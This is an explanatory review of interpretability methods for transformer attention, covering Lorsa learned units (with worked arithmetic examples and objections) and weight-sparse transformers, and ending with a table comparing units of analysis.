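Some widely used tools avoid choosing a unit of analysis for attention. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Circuit Tracer replaces a model's MLP layers with learned features but keeps the model's original attention, and it holds the attention patterns fixed while tracing a circuit. The circuit can include the information a head moves, but it does not explain why the head attended to that position. Kamath and colleagues tried to explain this with their feature-pair method.

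### Inside Low-Rank Sparse Attention

A Lorsa unit has query and key weights like an ordinary head's, but its value and output weights are single vectors, w_v and w_o. With aᵢⱼ for the unit's own attention weights and xⱼ for the residual stream, its activation at position i is one number:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ · w_v)

If a unit gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two positions where xⱼ · w_v is 4 and 1, its activation zᵢ is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. The unit then outputs 3.1 w_o if its activation is among the K largest at that token, and nothing otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between the sum of the units' outputs and the original layer's output.

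| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active at each token (K) | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Dimensions of queries and keys | 64 | 128 |

He and colleagues also wanted one-dimensional queries and keys, but the imitation became much worse when these had fewer dimensions than the original head's. They kept the original number of dimensions and, to save parameters, made groups of 64 or 128 units share one set of query and key weights. Apart from the limit on active units, such a group is nearly the same as an ordinary head. Even with sharing, each Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the layer it imitates.

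Lorsa imitates the original layer well, but in one comparison it left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. That rose to 12.4% when He and colleagues fixed the query and key weights at the original model's values. They conclude that training finds attention patterns the original weights don't contain. But the gap is small, which could also mean that most of the new patterns are unnecessary and the model's own would do almost as well. Lorsa generally had larger errors than an autoencoder on the same layer, but its task is harder because an autoencoder receives the output it has to reproduce.

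The readability comparison used GPT-4o to describe units and then predict their behaviour on text from those descriptions. Across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher than autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Scores for both methods fell in the deeper layers.

Many recovered units are narrow versions of known heads. In Pythia-160M, they include units for induction, succession, copy suppression and attending to the first token, and one that predicts an abbreviation from the preceding words. In some Llama-3.1-8B units, all later tokens attend to words on a single theme, such as the presidency.

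The arithmetic units in Llama-3.1-8B show how such narrow pieces can jointly identify a number. For "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Three more units identify 62 in the same way. One responds to numbers ending in 2, another to numbers from 55 to 99, and the third to numbers from 38 to 63.

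But even these units don't each have one simple description. The unit for numbers ending in 2 fits that description in addition problems. In subtraction it responds when the smaller number ends in 2, in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12, and in division only when the second number is 2. In ordinary text it also responds to phrases such as "a 2.8 drop". A researcher who tested the unit only on addition would predict its behaviour in multiplication badly. Testing whole heads on a narrow set of prompts can lead to the same mistake.

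### Objections to the learned units

The Lorsa units illustrate Luger and colleagues' earlier point that these methods break up functions such as copying. Pythia-160M has separate induction units for "you", for "ve", for last names, for abbreviations and for Italian, and three units in one layer share the description "Abbreviations in parentheses". No single unit implements the general rule of copying whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. He and colleagues regard the narrower units as cleaner versions of the same mechanism. This view is reasonable for explaining why the model predicted "you", but less so for explaining how it copies.

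Grouping units that share queries and keys might restore the larger function. He et al. found that units in the same group often have related but distinct roles, though in some groups they could find no clear relation.

A second difficulty is that the attention scores still have many dimensions, so the learned units' QK circuits are hard to interpret, as a head's are. He and colleagues treat this as a major limitation of Lorsa, but say it may reflect the model itself. An induction unit may have to match many different preceding tokens, and one dimension can't distinguish them all. Luger and colleagues likewise doubt that a sum of one-dimensional heads could approximate every real head. If they are right, better training won't remove the problem.

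Training also introduces errors that the original model does not contain, and the resulting units can depend on how many units researchers choose to train, how many they allow to be active and how many share their queries. Most of the Lorsa units that He and colleagues trained were inactive, as were most features of their attention autoencoders. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) proposes starting each group of Lorsa units in the subspace that one original head uses. This ties the units more closely to the model at the start, but training can still move them away from it.

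The share of Lorsa units spread over several heads is also uncertain. The figure discussed earlier was 25%, but the count in the appendix of the same paper gives about half.

Lorsa and the autoencoders tended to fail on the same layers and tokens, and He and colleagues suggest that both methods miss something about how the model represents information, such as features that are very rare or are not single directions. This matters for causal studies because a researcher who replaces the original layer with the imitation changes the prediction before ablating anything. Subtracting one unit's output from the original layer's output avoids that problem, but the result still depends on the direction the unit learned in training.

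Luger and colleagues suggest trying the methods on a few early heads that researchers can already understand. The line width head would be a good test because its three behaviours are known in advance.

### Models trained with sparse weights

Researchers can also change the model so that its own units are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron or channel connects to only a few others. This let them trace circuits for simple tasks through individual channels instead of whole heads.

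A channel is one coordinate of a head's output before the output matrix is applied. In an ordinary head these coordinates are arbitrary, because the weights can mix them without changing the head's final output. In a sparse head, such mixing would usually turn zeros into non-zero weights. Training for sparsity therefore favours some choices of coordinates over others, which makes single channels plausible units of analysis.

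*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) treats each attention-output channel and each MLP neuron in a 75%-sparse model as a separate unit. It looks for units that belong to the circuit for a compound task, such as AND combined with OR, but not to the circuits for its simpler parts. Replacing these units' activations with averages made the model less accurate on all five compound tasks, but it still gave exactly the right output at least 99.5% of the time on the simpler tasks. Ablations of heads often lack this specificity. However, the units included neurons as well as attention channels, so the result doesn't isolate what the attention channels contributed. The model also came from a single training run.

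Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser gave more readable circuits but a less capable model. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult, and even GPT-2 small has more than 100 million weights. Before using a sparse model's circuit to explain an ordinary model, researchers would also have to show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

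### The units compared

| Requirement | Heads | Singular directions | Learned units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function each | Most heads in GPT-2 small appear to have several | Likely under some conditions for QK directions, with no guarantee | Often narrower than heads, but one function may need many units |
| Faithful to the model's computation | Yes, the outputs add up exactly | Yes, the OV directions add up exactly once the attention pattern is known | Approximately, with 11% to 12% of the variance unexplained in one Lorsa comparison |
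| A list to search | Yes, 144 in GPT-2 small | Yes, at most 9,216 OV directions in GPT-2 small | Only after training, with about 6,000 Lorsa units per layer in Pythia-160M |
| A description that holds across ordinary text | For a few heads, such as the copy suppression head | For some, but many of the strongest in Llama-3.2-1B scored zero | For some, but a unit's rule can change with the task |
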